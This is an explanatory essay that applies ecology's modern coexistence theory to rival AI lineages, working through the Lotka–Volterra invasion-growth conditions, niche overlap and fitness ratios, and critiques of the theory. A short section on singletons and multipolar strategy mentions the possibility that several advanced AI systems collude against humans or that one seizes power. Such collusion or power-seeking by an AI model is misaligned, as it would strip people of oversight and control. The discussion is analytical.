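# Modern coexistence theory applied to competing AI lineages

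## Competitive exclusion, coexistence and the question about AI

Modern coexistence theory is a body of work in ecology on when competing species can live together indefinitely and when one will drive the others out. The ecologist Peter Chesson developed most of it from the early 1980s onwards. Later authors gave it its name, apparently as a nod to the Modern Evolutionary Synthesis, according to *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025). The theory explains the outcome of competition by how much competitors differ in what limits their growth and how large an overall advantage one has over the other. Neither factor requires the competitors to be alive. Companies, products and families of AI models also grow, run short of shared resources and sometimes disappear, so one can ask the same questions about them. The ecology has decades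 of theory and experiment behind it, but nobody appears to have published a full application of it to rival AI systems, and applying it to them is an extrapolation.

### The exclusion principle and the puzzle it leaves

The theory grew out of a blunter idea, the competitive exclusion principle, which the biologist Garrett Hardin (1960) summarized in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". The principle applies to two populations that do not interbreed, live in exactly the same way, and occupy the same territory. If one multiplies even slightly faster than the other, it will eventually displace the other completely. Hardin thought that in practice one always does multiply faster, because no two real processes run at precisely equal rates.

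His illustration was a savings bank with two depositors, one earning 2 per cent compound interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined balance reaches two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to what he holds. The confiscation doesn't change their relative shares, so the interest rates alone determine the outcome, and the second depositor eventually owns everything. The cap on the total represents the finite food and shelter of any habitat, and the interest represents reproduction. If the two start with equal balances and the bank pays interest once a year, the favoured depositor needs about 47,000 years to hold 99 per cent of the money. At rates of 2 and 20 per cent, he needs 28 years. Depending on the difference in growth rates, certain exclusion can be too slow for anyone to notice or finish within a career.

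Hardin acknowledged that the principle is hard to test. If two apparently identical species go on living together, ecologists keep the principle and conclude that the species differ in some way nobody has spotted yet. He defended this by comparison with Newton's first law, which also cannot be tested in isolation from the rest of mechanics. For more than a decade, Thomas Park and his collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, which gave the principle some support, but under some fixed conditions it was not always the same one, which complicated the picture. Hardin concluded that wherever competitors seem to coexist, something must explain it.

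Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, pointed out that many species of phytoplankton, the drifting algae of lakes and seas, live side by side, although the exclusion principle predicts that a single species should take over. Most of them need light, carbon dioxide and much the same minerals, and open water offers few separate places to specialise in. Experiments that added nutrients had also shown that natural waters are badly short of them in summer, so competition should be fierce.

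One way to approach the puzzle is to count limiting factors, which are anything that competitors use up or change and that in turn limits their growth. Nitrogen and light are examples, but Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, also include predators and refuges, since the abundance of the competitors affects these too. As Clark and colleagues recount, the ecologist Simon Levin showed that in a large class of models the number of species in stable equilibrium cannot exceed the number of limiting factors. So a lake with more species than nutrients must have other limiting factors or not be at equilibrium. Levin also warned that identifying the factors in a real system would be extremely difficult. Many rise and fall together, and a single resource that fluctuates can act like several. Ecologists therefore wanted a test of coexistence that did not start from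 a complete list of limiting factors.

### Recovery from rarity

Ecologists test for coexistence by asking what happens to each competitor when it becomes rare. In *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, Chesson (2000) treats coexistence as stable when every member of a community tends to recover from low density, and measures the strength of that stability by how fast members recover over the long run.

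The per-capita growth rate is the growth of a population divided by its size. A shop that goes from 40 regular customers to 44 has grown by 10 per cent, while one that goes from 1,000 to 1,020 has grown by only 2 per cent, although it gained more customers. The resident is the established competitor at its long-run level, where its average per-capita growth rate is zero. The invader is a competitor so rare that it feels the effects of the resident but has no noticeable effect of its own. In a test of two species, each takes the role of invader in turn, regardless of which arrived first. If both have a positive long-run growth rate in that role, neither can exclude the other, and they coexist. The test is less reliable with many species, and Clark and colleagues caution that positive growth rates for every invader do not guarantee that a species-rich community will persist.

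According to Chesson, a competitor does better when it is rare because some processes make each species limit its own growth more than it limits the growth of others. He calls these processes stabilizing mechanisms. For example, if two plants draw water from different depths, a plant that becomes common mostly dries out its own layer of soil. Equalizing mechanisms shrink the average advantage that one species has over another, without giving either an extra advantage for being rare. Stable coexistence requires stabilizing mechanisms, but equalizing mechanisms reduce the amount of stabilization needed.

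Two cafés on one street show the difference between stabilizing and equalizing mechanisms. Suppose they sell the same coffee to the same people at the same hours. The café with lower costs can undercut the other and take every customer. (The mathematician Joseph Bertrand argued in 1883 that if two merchants sold identical goods, whichever cut its price would attract all the business, and Hardin counted this as an early grasp of the exclusion principle.) Now suppose that one café opens at six for commuters, the other stays open until midnight, and they overlap only at lunch. As the early café grows, it mainly uses up its own supply of early customers. If the late café shrinks to three tables, there are still evening customers with nowhere to sit, so a fourth table would fill at once. The same would be true of the early café if it shrank. The different opening hours are a stabilizing mechanism.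 A rent cut for the café with higher costs would be an equalizing mechanism. It would narrow the gap between the cafés, but it would be worth as much per table when that café was thriving as when it was nearly gone. If the two still served the same people at the same hours, the rent cut would only postpone the closure.

Strong competition therefore does not by itself exclude the weaker competitor. Chesson (2013), in *Species Competition and Predation*, points out that the consequences of competition between species depend on its strength relative to competition within each species. Two competitors may seriously harm each other and still coexist, provided each harms itself more than it harms the other.

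A niche difference can also be real but too small for both competitors to persist. Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine (2007) showed this in *A niche for neutrality* with a model of two annual plants. In one case, the plants could multiply 8.1-fold and 11.9-fold a year when uncrowded, and each suppressed the other species 55 per cent as strongly as its own. Both species persisted. They then widened the gap to 7.2-fold and 12.8-fold, and the weaker species died out, even though the suppression, and therefore the niche difference, was the same. Much of the argument over AI depends on which of these two cases is the closer analogy.

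Neutral theory assumes the opposite extreme, in which species have no niche differences and no difference in average fitness. Neither of two such species drives the other out, but no mechanism helps a species recover when it declines, so chance eventually removes one. Chesson describes such coexistence as unstable, with diversity slowly decaying. Seeing several competitors living together at one moment is therefore weak evidence that they will continue to do so. They may be coexisting stably, they may be closely matched and drifting, or one may be slowly excluding the others.

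### AI lineages as competitors

Asking the same question about AI requires deciding what corresponds to a species. Here, an AI lineage is a line of models that succeed one another under one developer, or that descend from common weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). A lineage counts as one competitor even as versions replace each other, so it does not die out when a developer retires a model in favour of its successor, just as an oak species does not die out when one generation gives way to the next. Openly released weights can start a lineage with no single owner, as different groups adapt the model and pass on their versions.

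Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use "lineage" in a similar sense. They write that the running copies within a lineage may share weights, training infrastructure and computing resources. Lineages replicate through deployment and through distillation (training one model to imitate another), and they compete for computing resources, capital and attention. Lo and Zhao also model natural selection among lineages, but the test of recovery from rarity requires only populations that grow and share some limits. Their title refers to coexistence between humans and AI, which is different from coexistence among AI lineages. A world in which several AI lineages coexist could be good or bad for people.

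The other terms carry over fairly directly. Compute and customer spending could be limiting factors. A lineage's per-capita growth rate is its growth per unit of existing use, or per running copy. The resident might be a lineage with most of the world's users, and the invader might be a newcomer or a former leader that has lost nearly all its users. The test's assumption that the resident has settled at a long-run level already looks doubtful, because AI developers release new frontier models every few months.

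### Persistence, comparable power and mutual restraint

Interest in whether AI lineages can coexist comes largely from a disagreement about where AI development leads. In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) introduced the term singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it would effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government could be a singleton, and so could a sufficiently powerful AI system. Bostrom thought that life originating on Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and he described a decisive lead in AI as one possible route. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more specific forecast among present-day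 experts, the dominance doctrine, which holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else.

Others expect, or hope for, a world in which several powerful AIs or AI-armed states hold one another in check. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, contrasts a "Multipolar Strategy" of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness with letting one project monopolise advanced AI. Bostrom saw large benefits in a singleton that could end arms races, but he also pointed out that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. When one state among many adopts ruinous policies, others can overtake it, its people can leave, and its reformers have examples to copy.

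A hope that depends on rival AI lineages involves three separate claims: that the rivals will persist, that they will have comparable power, and that they will restrain one another. Coexistence theory bears only on whether they will persist.

A competitor can persist without equalling its rivals, because recovery from rarity requires only that its population grow when small, whatever share it finally reaches. A plant that covers 1 per cent of a meadow may be secure there. By the same reasoning, an AI lineage that held on to one language or one profession could last indefinitely beside a rival a hundred times its size. It could even last inside a singleton, since Bostrom allows that one might contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals. However, a small lineage would not be in a strong bargaining position, even if its survival were secure. *Superintelligent Agents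 Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point about humans facing more powerful AIs, arguing that negotiation relies on a balance of power and that strong imbalances between human groups have generally gone badly for the weaker side.

Two lineages can have comparable power without both persisting. If they grow at nearly equal rates and have no niche difference, they would look evenly matched for a while, and an observer might mistake this for a lasting balance.

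Restraint does not follow from the other two either. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers a world with several artificial general intelligences, systems able to do most of what people can do. Humans might try to play them against each other, but the systems might also collude, possibly against humans. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that a single system with no net reason to refrain from seizing power could destabilise the whole arrangement. Its proofs cover only one system facing one human party. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a proposal for dividing power among people, states, enterprises and AI, also treats these matters separately. Its suggested indicators of stability cover whether capabilities, data and computing resources are spread across many holders and, separately, whether each party can effectively check the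 others.

There may even be some tension between competitors' ability to coexist and their ability to restrain each other. Competitors coexist stably when each limits itself more than it limits its rival, which is easiest when they need different things. Two AI lineages that served different customers on different hardware would have good prospects of coexisting, but they might also rarely restrain each other.

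## Niche overlap, fitness ratio and the condition for coexistence

The test of recovery from rarity reduces to a short formula when there are only two competitors and each unit of either one slows growth by a fixed amount. The formula uses the niche overlap and the fitness ratio to give the largest fitness difference that a given niche difference can offset. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, point to a derivation that Vandermeer published in 1975. The symbols below follow the 2019 paper.

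### The Lotka–Volterra equations

The derivation starts from equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s. For a single population of size N, the equation is

dN/dt = rN(1 − αN)

Here dN/dt is how fast the population changes. The intrinsic growth rate, r, is the per-capita growth rate of a population too small for crowding to slow it. The coefficient α is the fraction of r lost for each unit of population size. If α is 0.001, a population of 100 grows at 90 per cent of its uncrowded per-capita rate, a population of 500 grows at half of it, a population of 1,000 does not grow, and a larger one shrinks. The population therefore settles at 1/α from any starting size above zero.

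With two competitors, each equation gains a term for the rival:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − α₂₂N₂ − α₂₁N₁)

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and r₁ and r₂ are their intrinsic growth rates. In each of the four competition coefficients, α, the first subscript marks the competitor that loses growth and the second marks the competitor that causes the loss. So competitor 1 loses a fraction α₁₂ of its intrinsic growth rate for each unit of competitor 2, and a fraction α₁₁ for each unit of its own population.

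These equations have no separate terms for limiting factors because the coefficients already include their effects. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (Cui, Marsland and Mehta, 2024) derives the coefficients from the ecologist Robert MacArthur's model of consumers living on several resources. In that model, competitor 2 has a large effect on competitor 1 if it depletes the resources that competitor 1 needs. A resource contributes more to this effect if it is valuable, if the environment can hold a lot of it, and if it recovers slowly.

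For two AI lineages, N₁ and N₂ could be how much each is used. The coefficient α₂₁ would then be the fraction of its growth that lineage 2 loses for each unit of use lineage 1 receives. Nobody appears to have estimated all four coefficients for a pair of AI lineages, so the examples below use invented numbers.

### Growing from rarity

Suppose that competitor 2 is the resident. With its rival almost absent, it settles at 1/α₂₂. Competitor 1 is the invader, and it is so rare that its effect on itself, α₁₁N₁, is practically zero. Putting N₂ = 1/α₂₂ into the first equation and dividing by N₁ gives competitor 1's invasion growth rate:

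r₁(1 − α₁₂/α₂₂)

Swapping the roles gives the invasion growth rate of competitor 2:

r₂(1 − α₂₁/α₁₁)

Both intrinsic growth rates are positive, so they affect how fast an invader's population changes, but not whether it grows or shrinks. Competitor 1 recovers from rarity if α₁₂ is smaller than α₂₂, and competitor 2 recovers if α₂₁ is smaller than α₁₁.

Competitor 1's recovery depends on how much room for growth the resident leaves, not on competitor 1's effect on itself. The resident grows until its own crowding stops it. If each unit of the resident reduces the invader's growth by a smaller fraction than it reduces the resident's own growth, the invader can still grow when the resident has stopped.

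Bovier and Kraut (2026) prove in *Stochastic individual-based models* that two competitors of this kind have a strictly stable equilibrium together exactly when both invasion growth rates are positive. At such an equilibrium, the populations return to their previous levels after any small disturbance. The test of mutual recovery is therefore always correct for these equations, although it can mislead in models where a population needs a minimum size to grow.

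### From four coefficients to two numbers

Coexistence therefore requires two ratios to be below 1. The first, α₂₁/α₁₁, compares competitor 1's effect on its rival with its effect on itself. The second, α₁₂/α₂₂, makes the same comparison for competitor 2. Modern coexistence theory re-expresses these ratios as their average and the imbalance between them.

The average is the niche overlap, ρ (the Greek letter rho). It is the square root of the two ratios multiplied together:

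ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁ / (α₁₁α₂₂))

The imbalance is the fitness ratio, κ₁/κ₂ (κ is kappa). It is the square root of α₂₁/α₁₁ divided by α₁₂/α₂₂:

κ₁/κ₂ = √(α₂₁α₂₂ / (α₁₁α₁₂))

The niche overlap, ρ, is 1 when the competitors limit each other, on average, as strongly as they limit themselves, and close to 0 when they limit each other far less than they limit themselves. The niche difference is 1 − ρ. Competitor 1 has the overall advantage if the fitness ratio is above 1, and competitor 2 has it if the ratio is below 1.

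Multiplying ρ by the fitness ratio gives back α₂₁/α₁₁, and dividing ρ by the fitness ratio gives back α₁₂/α₂₂. The two invasion growth rates can therefore take this form:

Competitor 1: r₁(1 − ρ ÷ (κ₁/κ₂))

Competitor 2: r₂(1 − ρ × (κ₁/κ₂))

The first is positive exactly when κ₁/κ₂ is greater than ρ. The second is positive exactly when κ₁/κ₂ is less than 1/ρ. Both competitors can recover from rarity, and so coexist, exactly when

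ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

A result in Bovier and Kraut's notes also implies that, if the overlap is below 1, each population approaches the same final level regardless of the starting levels, as long as both populations are present at the start.

MacArthur's model gives both numbers a more concrete meaning. Suppose two consumers share two foods, grass and clover, that are equally valuable and abundant and recover equally fast. The first consumer eats three units of grass for every unit of clover, and the second does the reverse. Each consumer's effect on the other is proportional to 3 × 1 + 1 × 3, or 6, and its effect on itself to 3 × 3 + 1 × 1, or 10, so the overlap is 6/10, or 0.6. If the first consumer doubled its intake of both foods, the overlap would still be 0.6, because it depends on the mix of foods, not the total amount.

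The total amount affects fitness instead. Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, calculates κ for this model by taking the most a consumer could harvest when its resources are at full abundance, subtracting what it needs to maintain itself, and dividing the result by the sensitivity of its growth to changes in the resources. The word "fitness" can be confusing here because in evolutionary biology it usually means a population's long-run growth rate. Two coexisting competitors both have a long-run growth rate of zero, so by that standard they are equally fit. For this reason Barabás and colleagues prefer "competitive advantage".

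### A worked example

In an example with α₁₁ = 1, α₁₂ = 0.6, α₂₁ = 0.9 and α₂₂ = 1.5, competitor 1 alone would settle at 1/1 = 1 and competitor 2 alone at 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67. Each unit of competitor 1 affects its rival 0.9 times as much as it affects itself. For competitor 2, this ratio is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. The niche overlap is therefore √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, and the fitness ratio is √(0.9/0.4) = 1.5.

The competitors coexist when the fitness ratio lies between 0.6 and 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A ratio of 1.5 is inside that range, so both persist, although competitor 2 does so narrowly. If both intrinsic growth rates are 1 per year, competitor 1 has an invasion growth rate of 0.6 per year and doubles about every 14 months when rare. Competitor 2 has an invasion growth rate of 0.1 per year and takes about seven years to double when rare.

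Growth stops for both competitors when the brackets in the two Lotka–Volterra equations equal zero:

N₁ + 0.6N₂ = 1

0.9N₁ + 1.5N₂ = 1

The two competitors coexist stably at N₁ = 0.9375 and N₂ ≈ 0.104, a ratio of 9 to 1. Competitor 1 is about 6 per cent below the level it would reach alone, while competitor 2 is 84 per cent below its own.

Multiplying α₂₁ and α₂₂ by 4/3 raises them to 1.2 and 2. The fraction of its intrinsic growth rate that competitor 2 loses to each unit of either population then rises by a third. This could happen if that growth rate fell by a quarter, from 1 to 0.75 per year, while the absolute loss per unit stayed the same.

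The overlap is still 0.6, because α₂₁ is in the numerator of the formula for ρ and α₂₂ is in the denominator, so the two increases cancel. Both are in the numerator of the fitness ratio, which rises from 1.5 to 2. This exceeds 1.67, so competitor 1 excludes competitor 2. When rare, competitor 2 now has a growth rate of −0.15 per year, so it halves about every four and a half years.

Competitor 2's share shrinks steadily as the fitness ratio approaches this limit. If α₂₁ and α₂₂ change together so that the overlap stays at 0.6, the two competitors are equally common at a fitness ratio of 1. Competitor 1 outnumbers competitor 2 by 9 to 1 at a ratio of 1.5 and by 25 to 1 at 1.6, and competitor 2 disappears at 1.67. A competitor close to the limit is therefore already rare, and a moderate further loss of fitness would remove it.

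### How much overlap a fitness difference allows

Rearranging the condition shows that, if competitor 1 is the fitter of the two, competitor 2 can survive only if the overlap ρ is less than 1 divided by the fitness ratio. The last column of the table applies this limit to the earlier example of two consumers of grass and clover with mirror-image diets. It gives the degree of specialization at which their overlap falls to the limit, so they would need to specialize slightly more than this to coexist.

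| Fitness ratio | Overlap must be below | Niche difference must be above | Preferred food to other food, at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 9.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 20 to 1 |

Two competitors with nearly equal fitness can coexist if the resources they use differ slightly, but if one has a tenfold fitness advantage, the other survives only if they use almost entirely different resources. A competitor that looks ten times better on size, price or test scores does not necessarily belong in the bottom row of the table, because the fitness ratio is not a ratio of any of those measures.

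In experiments, even well-matched competitors can be close to the limit for coexistence. Narwani and others (2013), as described by Barabás and colleagues, grew species of phytoplankton together in a chemostat, a laboratory vessel with a steady inflow of nutrients. All but one of the fitness ratios were below 1.3, and a ratio of 1.3 allows an overlap of no more than 0.77. The measured overlaps ran from 0.65 to 1.1. Above 1, whichever competitor is established first can keep the other out. Narwani and others concluded that only about half of the species should coexist. The chemostat may be partly responsible, since such a uniform environment gives species few ways to differ.

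### Why equalizing is not enough

An equalizing mechanism moves the fitness ratio towards 1. This can prevent the exclusion of a competitor that already has some niche difference. In the worked example, where the overlap is 0.6, reducing the ratio from 2 to 1.5 allows the competitors to coexist.

Equalizing mechanisms cannot produce coexistence without a niche difference. If the niche overlap ρ is 1, then 1/ρ is also 1, and the condition requires a fitness ratio both greater than 1 and less than 1, which is impossible. A competitor with a fitness disadvantage, however small, has a negative invasion growth rate.

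When niches overlap completely, equalizing slows exclusion but does not prevent it, as with Hardin's two depositors. Competitor 2's invasion growth rate is then r₂(1 − κ₁/κ₂). If r₂ is 1 per year and the fitness ratio κ₁/κ₂ is 2, competitor 2's abundance halves about every eight months once it is rare. At a ratio of 1.1 it halves about every seven years, and at 1.01 about every 69 years.

In the remaining case, the overlap and the fitness ratio are both exactly 1, and both invasion growth rates are zero. Every mixture for which α₁₁N₁ + α₂₂N₂ = 1 is then an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a line. If both coefficients are 1, for example, splits of 50–50, 90–10 and 99–1 are all equilibria. Bovier and Kraut point out that such equilibria are not strictly stable. If chance moves the split from 50–50 to 60–40, nothing moves it back. Neutral theory assumes this case, in which the shares drift.

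Adler and colleagues simulated cases like these with their model of two annual plants. When the plants were identical, both persisted in simulations without chance, but random variation in births could eliminate one of them. When the plants had no niche difference but one could multiply 9.8-fold a year and the other 10.2-fold, the second excluded the first even without chance.

### How a niche difference protects a weak competitor

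A stabilizing mechanism lowers the overlap, which widens the range of fitness ratios that allow coexistence. In the earlier case, competitor 1 excluded competitor 2 with an overlap of 0.6 and a fitness ratio of 2. If the competitors' needs diverge so that each has a third less effect on the other, while their effects on themselves stay the same, α₁₂ falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and α₂₁ falls from 1.2 to 0.8. The overlap drops to 0.4, which raises the upper limit on the fitness ratio to 2.5. The fitness ratio is still 2, so both competitors persist, in a proportion of 8 to 1.

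Chesson explains this by multiplying the fitness ratio by the niche overlap, ρ. A fitter competitor harms its rival only to the extent that they overlap, so it can exclude the rival only if this product is greater than 1. With an overlap of two-thirds, the fitter competitor needs a fitness ratio above 3/2 to exclude the other.

A small overlap can offset a large fitness advantage. Suppose competitor 1 has a tenfold fitness advantage but the overlap is only 0.05. Their product is 0.5, so competitor 1, at its full level, reduces competitor 2's growth rate to half its intrinsic value. Competitor 2 can still grow when rare, and it settles at about half the level it would reach alone. As the overlap approaches zero, the fitness ratio needed for exclusion rises without limit.

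A niche difference cannot save a competitor that would fail even without rivals. The derivation assumes that each competitor has a positive intrinsic growth rate, meaning that it could sustain itself alone. A café that loses money even with no rivals nearby will close, however unusual its opening hours are. An AI lineage would likewise fail if its niche earned too little to pay for running its models. The size a competitor would reach alone also matters, because one that keeps half of a very small market is left with very little.

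Besides separate resources, mechanisms that depend on fluctuation can stabilize coexistence. In the storage effect, each competitor does well when competition is light and can carry the gains through bad periods. In relative nonlinearity, competitors respond differently to swings in a shared limiting factor. In growth-density covariance, a rare competitor becomes concentrated in the places where it grows best.

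Ecologists have tried to measure how much stabilization contributes to coexistence in real communities. In research that Barabás and colleagues review, Adler and others (2010) fitted a population model to perennial plants in Idaho and then removed the stabilizing mechanisms from the model, which would be impossible in the field. Every species had a large positive growth rate when rare with the mechanisms in place, but without them all these growth rates were small and some were negative. Niche differences in that community were much stronger than coexistence required.

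*Niche differences, not fitness differences, explain predicted coexistence across ecological groups* (Buche, Spaak and colleagues, 2022) supports the same conclusion with a broader comparison, using measurements from 29 papers on phytoplankton, bacteria and yeast, and annual and perennial plants. It converts the measurements to a single definition of niche and fitness differences, which for two Lotka–Volterra competitors agrees with the square-root formula above, and covers the 953 pairs of species that could be analysed. The pairs predicted to coexist had larger niche differences than the other pairs, but not smaller fitness differences.

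Buche and colleagues calculated these outcomes from the same niche and fitness differences that they then compared, and did not observe the pairs over many generations, so the result cannot confirm that the theory predicts real coexistence. It does show that niche difference, rather than fitness difference, separates the pairs predicted to coexist from the others. Across these groups, the pairs predicted to coexist were typically not closely matched in fitness, but their niche differences were large enough to offset the mismatch.

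Equalizing mattered more in a set of studies of annual plants in California, which Barabás and colleagues also review. Godoy and others (2014) found that closely related species were more likely to coexist than distant relatives, because they were more evenly matched as competitors. In the same system, Kraft and others (2015) looked for the traits responsible for niche differences. Most single traits gave one species an advantage over the other, and only complex combinations of traits were associated with stabilization. Two competitors can therefore differ in many visible ways but have little niche difference.

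## How far the split between niche and fitness can be trusted

For two competitors that obey the Lotka–Volterra equations, the coexistence condition follows by algebra. But ecologists disagree about whether niche overlap and the fitness ratio describe two separate processes. They also disagree about how far the test of recovery from rarity applies to real communities, which may have many species, small populations or changing conditions.

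### One change usually moves both numbers

Song and colleagues argue that a process can rarely change niche overlap or the fitness ratio without changing the other, although diagrams of the theory usually put them on separate axes as if they were independent. All four competition coefficients appear in both formulas, so changing a single coefficient always changes both numbers. The table starts from the earlier worked example, with α₁₁ = 1, α₁₂ = 0.6, α₂₁ = 0.9, α₂₂ = 1.5 and both intrinsic growth rates at 1 per year.

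| Change | Niche overlap | Fitness ratio | Highest ratio that allows coexistence | Competitor 1's growth when rare | Competitor 2's growth when rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| α₂₁ falls from 0.9 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| α₁₂ falls from 0.6 to 0.27 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 0.82 | 0.1 |

Both changes reduce the overlap from 0.6 to 0.4, but the weaker competitor, competitor 2, benefits only when competitor 1 does less harm to it (α₂₁ falls). The fitness gap then closes too, and competitor 2 recovers from rarity six times as fast. If competitor 2 instead does less harm to competitor 1 (α₁₂ falls), the fitness gap widens just enough to cancel the benefit of the lower overlap. Competitor 2 recovers no faster than before, and its long-run level drops from 0.104 to 0.079 because competitor 1 has become more abundant.

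By the same algebra, if a new capability let one AI lineage win customers that only its rival had served, α₂₁ would rise, increasing both the overlap and the fitness ratio.

Changing the niche difference or the fitness ratio alone requires a coordinated change in at least two coefficients, and Song and colleagues doubt that natural processes often produce such a change. In MacArthur's model, the supply of resources and the consumers' death rates affect only the fitness ratio, but a shift in what a consumer prefers to eat changes both numbers unless the two consumers' preferences satisfy exact mathematical relations.

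In one real example, ecologists had expected the changes that plants cause in soil microbes to help rare species, because each species would make the soil worse for itself. Experiments did find such niche differences, but they also found that the microbes often favoured one plant so strongly that the fitness difference overwhelmed the niche difference (Adler, Detto and colleagues, *What Have We Learned From Empirical Applications of Modern Coexistence Theory?*, 2026).

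### Very similar competitors

If niche and fitness differences could vary independently, very similar species could easily coexist, because their fitness would be almost equal and a tiny niche difference would be enough. Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine made this argument in 2007, and other ecologists have treated it as something the theory proves. Barabás and colleagues reply that the theory does not prove this, because the difference that separates the species' niches also separates them in fitness.

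We can check this numerically with Song and colleagues' formulas. Suppose two birds eat seeds, and seed sizes are measured from the most plentiful size, which counts as 0. The supply of seeds follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Each bird's diet also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the size it prefers. Bird 1 prefers size 0.5, which is closer to 0 than any preference we try for bird 2, so bird 1 is always fitter.

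| Size bird 2 prefers | Niche overlap | Highest fitness ratio that allows coexistence | Actual fitness ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.011 | Bird 2 dies out |
| 1.0 | 0.939 | 1.064 | 1.078 | Bird 2 dies out |
| 1.5 | 0.779 | 1.284 | 1.221 | Both persist |

Bird 2 persists only if it prefers seeds larger than about 1.17. As its preference approaches bird 1's, the niche difference shrinks faster than the fitness difference. Halving a small gap between the birds' preferences roughly halves the fitness difference but cuts the niche difference to a quarter. In this example, very similar birds can both persist only if bird 1 prefers exactly the most plentiful size, because a small shift away from that size barely lowers bird 2's fitness. Two identical birds would also persist, but only in the neutral sense.

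If AI lineages behaved the same way, a slight difference between two near-copies would be more likely to determine which one wins than to let both persist.

### More than two competitors

Barabás and colleagues also reject the claim that weakening competition between species, relative to competition within them, always stabilizes a community. The claim holds for two species, but they give a counterexample with three.

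The three species are evenly spaced along a single trait, so neighbours compete more strongly than the two end species do. At one spacing in the model, neighbours suppress each other 94 per cent as strongly as they suppress themselves, while the figure for the two end species is 37 per cent. The middle species grows about 22 per cent faster than the others when uncrowded, which gives all three the same invasion growth rate and therefore no fitness differences.

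Every species limits itself more than it limits any other, yet none can recover from rarity. The two end species can coexist, and together they exclude the middle one. If the middle species is established first, it excludes both of the others. Three identical species would have coexisted neutrally, so spacing them slightly apart makes coexistence harder, even though it weakens the competition between them.

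The test of recovery from rarity can give the wrong answer for more than two species. In another of Barabás and colleagues' examples, three species have a stable equilibrium together, but if species 1 is removed, species 2 can eliminate species 3. Species 1 then cannot invade when only species 2 is present. The test therefore predicts that the three cannot coexist, although species 1 recovers easily from low numbers while both others are present.

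The opposite error can occur when competition works like rock-paper-scissors. If rock becomes rare, scissors eliminates paper, and rock can then invade because it beats scissors. Paper and scissors can also invade when rare, so all three pass the test. When they live together, however, their numbers may swing more and more widely until each comes close to extinction.

Experiments differ in how often results from pairs of species fail to predict the outcome among three. In *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion*, a study of yeast and bacteria, the outcomes of paired cultures were inconsistent with 8 of 36 three-species cultures, and the yeast unexpectedly survived in all eight. In *Interspecies bacterial competition regulates community assembly in the C. elegans intestine*, pairs did predict the outcomes of trios of gut bacteria in a small laboratory worm.

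### The split as a summary

Neither group of critics wants to discard the split. Barabás and colleagues compare it to a country's gross domestic product and its Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality), which summarize an economy without explaining it. Song and colleagues recommend treating stabilization and equalization as combined effects of many processes, not as the causes of coexistence.

The version of the theory for any number of species defines stabilization as the average of all the species' invasion growth rates, after adjusting for how sensitive each species is to competition. A species' fitness advantage is its own adjusted rate minus that average. Two species with adjusted rates of 10 and 10 have an average of 10, and so do two species with rates of 21 and −1, but only the first pair coexists. Adding a species' fitness advantage to the average gives back its adjusted growth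 rate, so requiring stabilization to outweigh every fitness disadvantage is the same as requiring every species to be able to grow when rare.

(The two-species formulas are not a special case of this version. Song and colleagues show that both predict coexistence in the same cases but assign different values to stabilization and fitness, although ecologists use the same words for both.)

A species' fitness in this sense depends on its rival and the environment. In rock-paper-scissors competition, rock has a positive fitness advantage against scissors and a negative one against paper, and a change in the environment can alter either. An AI lineage would likewise have a fitness ratio only relative to a particular rival under particular conditions.

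Adler and colleagues, including Song, defend the theory in their 2026 review. They accept that there is no single correct way to divide up an invasion growth rate, and that niche and fitness differences cannot explain biologically why species coexist. In their view, a division is worth making if it helps answer the question at hand, and its generality lets ecologists compare communities that work in quite different ways.

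Barabás and colleagues cite Stump and Chesson (2017) as a useful application of the split. That study considered a trade-off in which some species compete well but are vulnerable to predators, while others compete poorly but are less vulnerable. It used the split to show that the trade-off mainly affects which species wins and does little to help whichever is rare, though one might expect it to help them coexist.

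### Penalties for being rare and changing conditions

The test of recovery from rarity can give the wrong answer even with two competitors if they have a strong Allee effect, a penalty for being rare that is severe enough to make a small population shrink. Barabás and colleagues describe a model in which each of two species dies out if its density falls below 0.5. A species living alone settles at 2 if it starts above that threshold. Neither species can invade when rare, so both fail the test, but they coexist at about 1.86 each if both start at high enough densities. Adler and colleagues respond that the standard theory still works when Allee effects are weak, and that strong ones require only a small modification.

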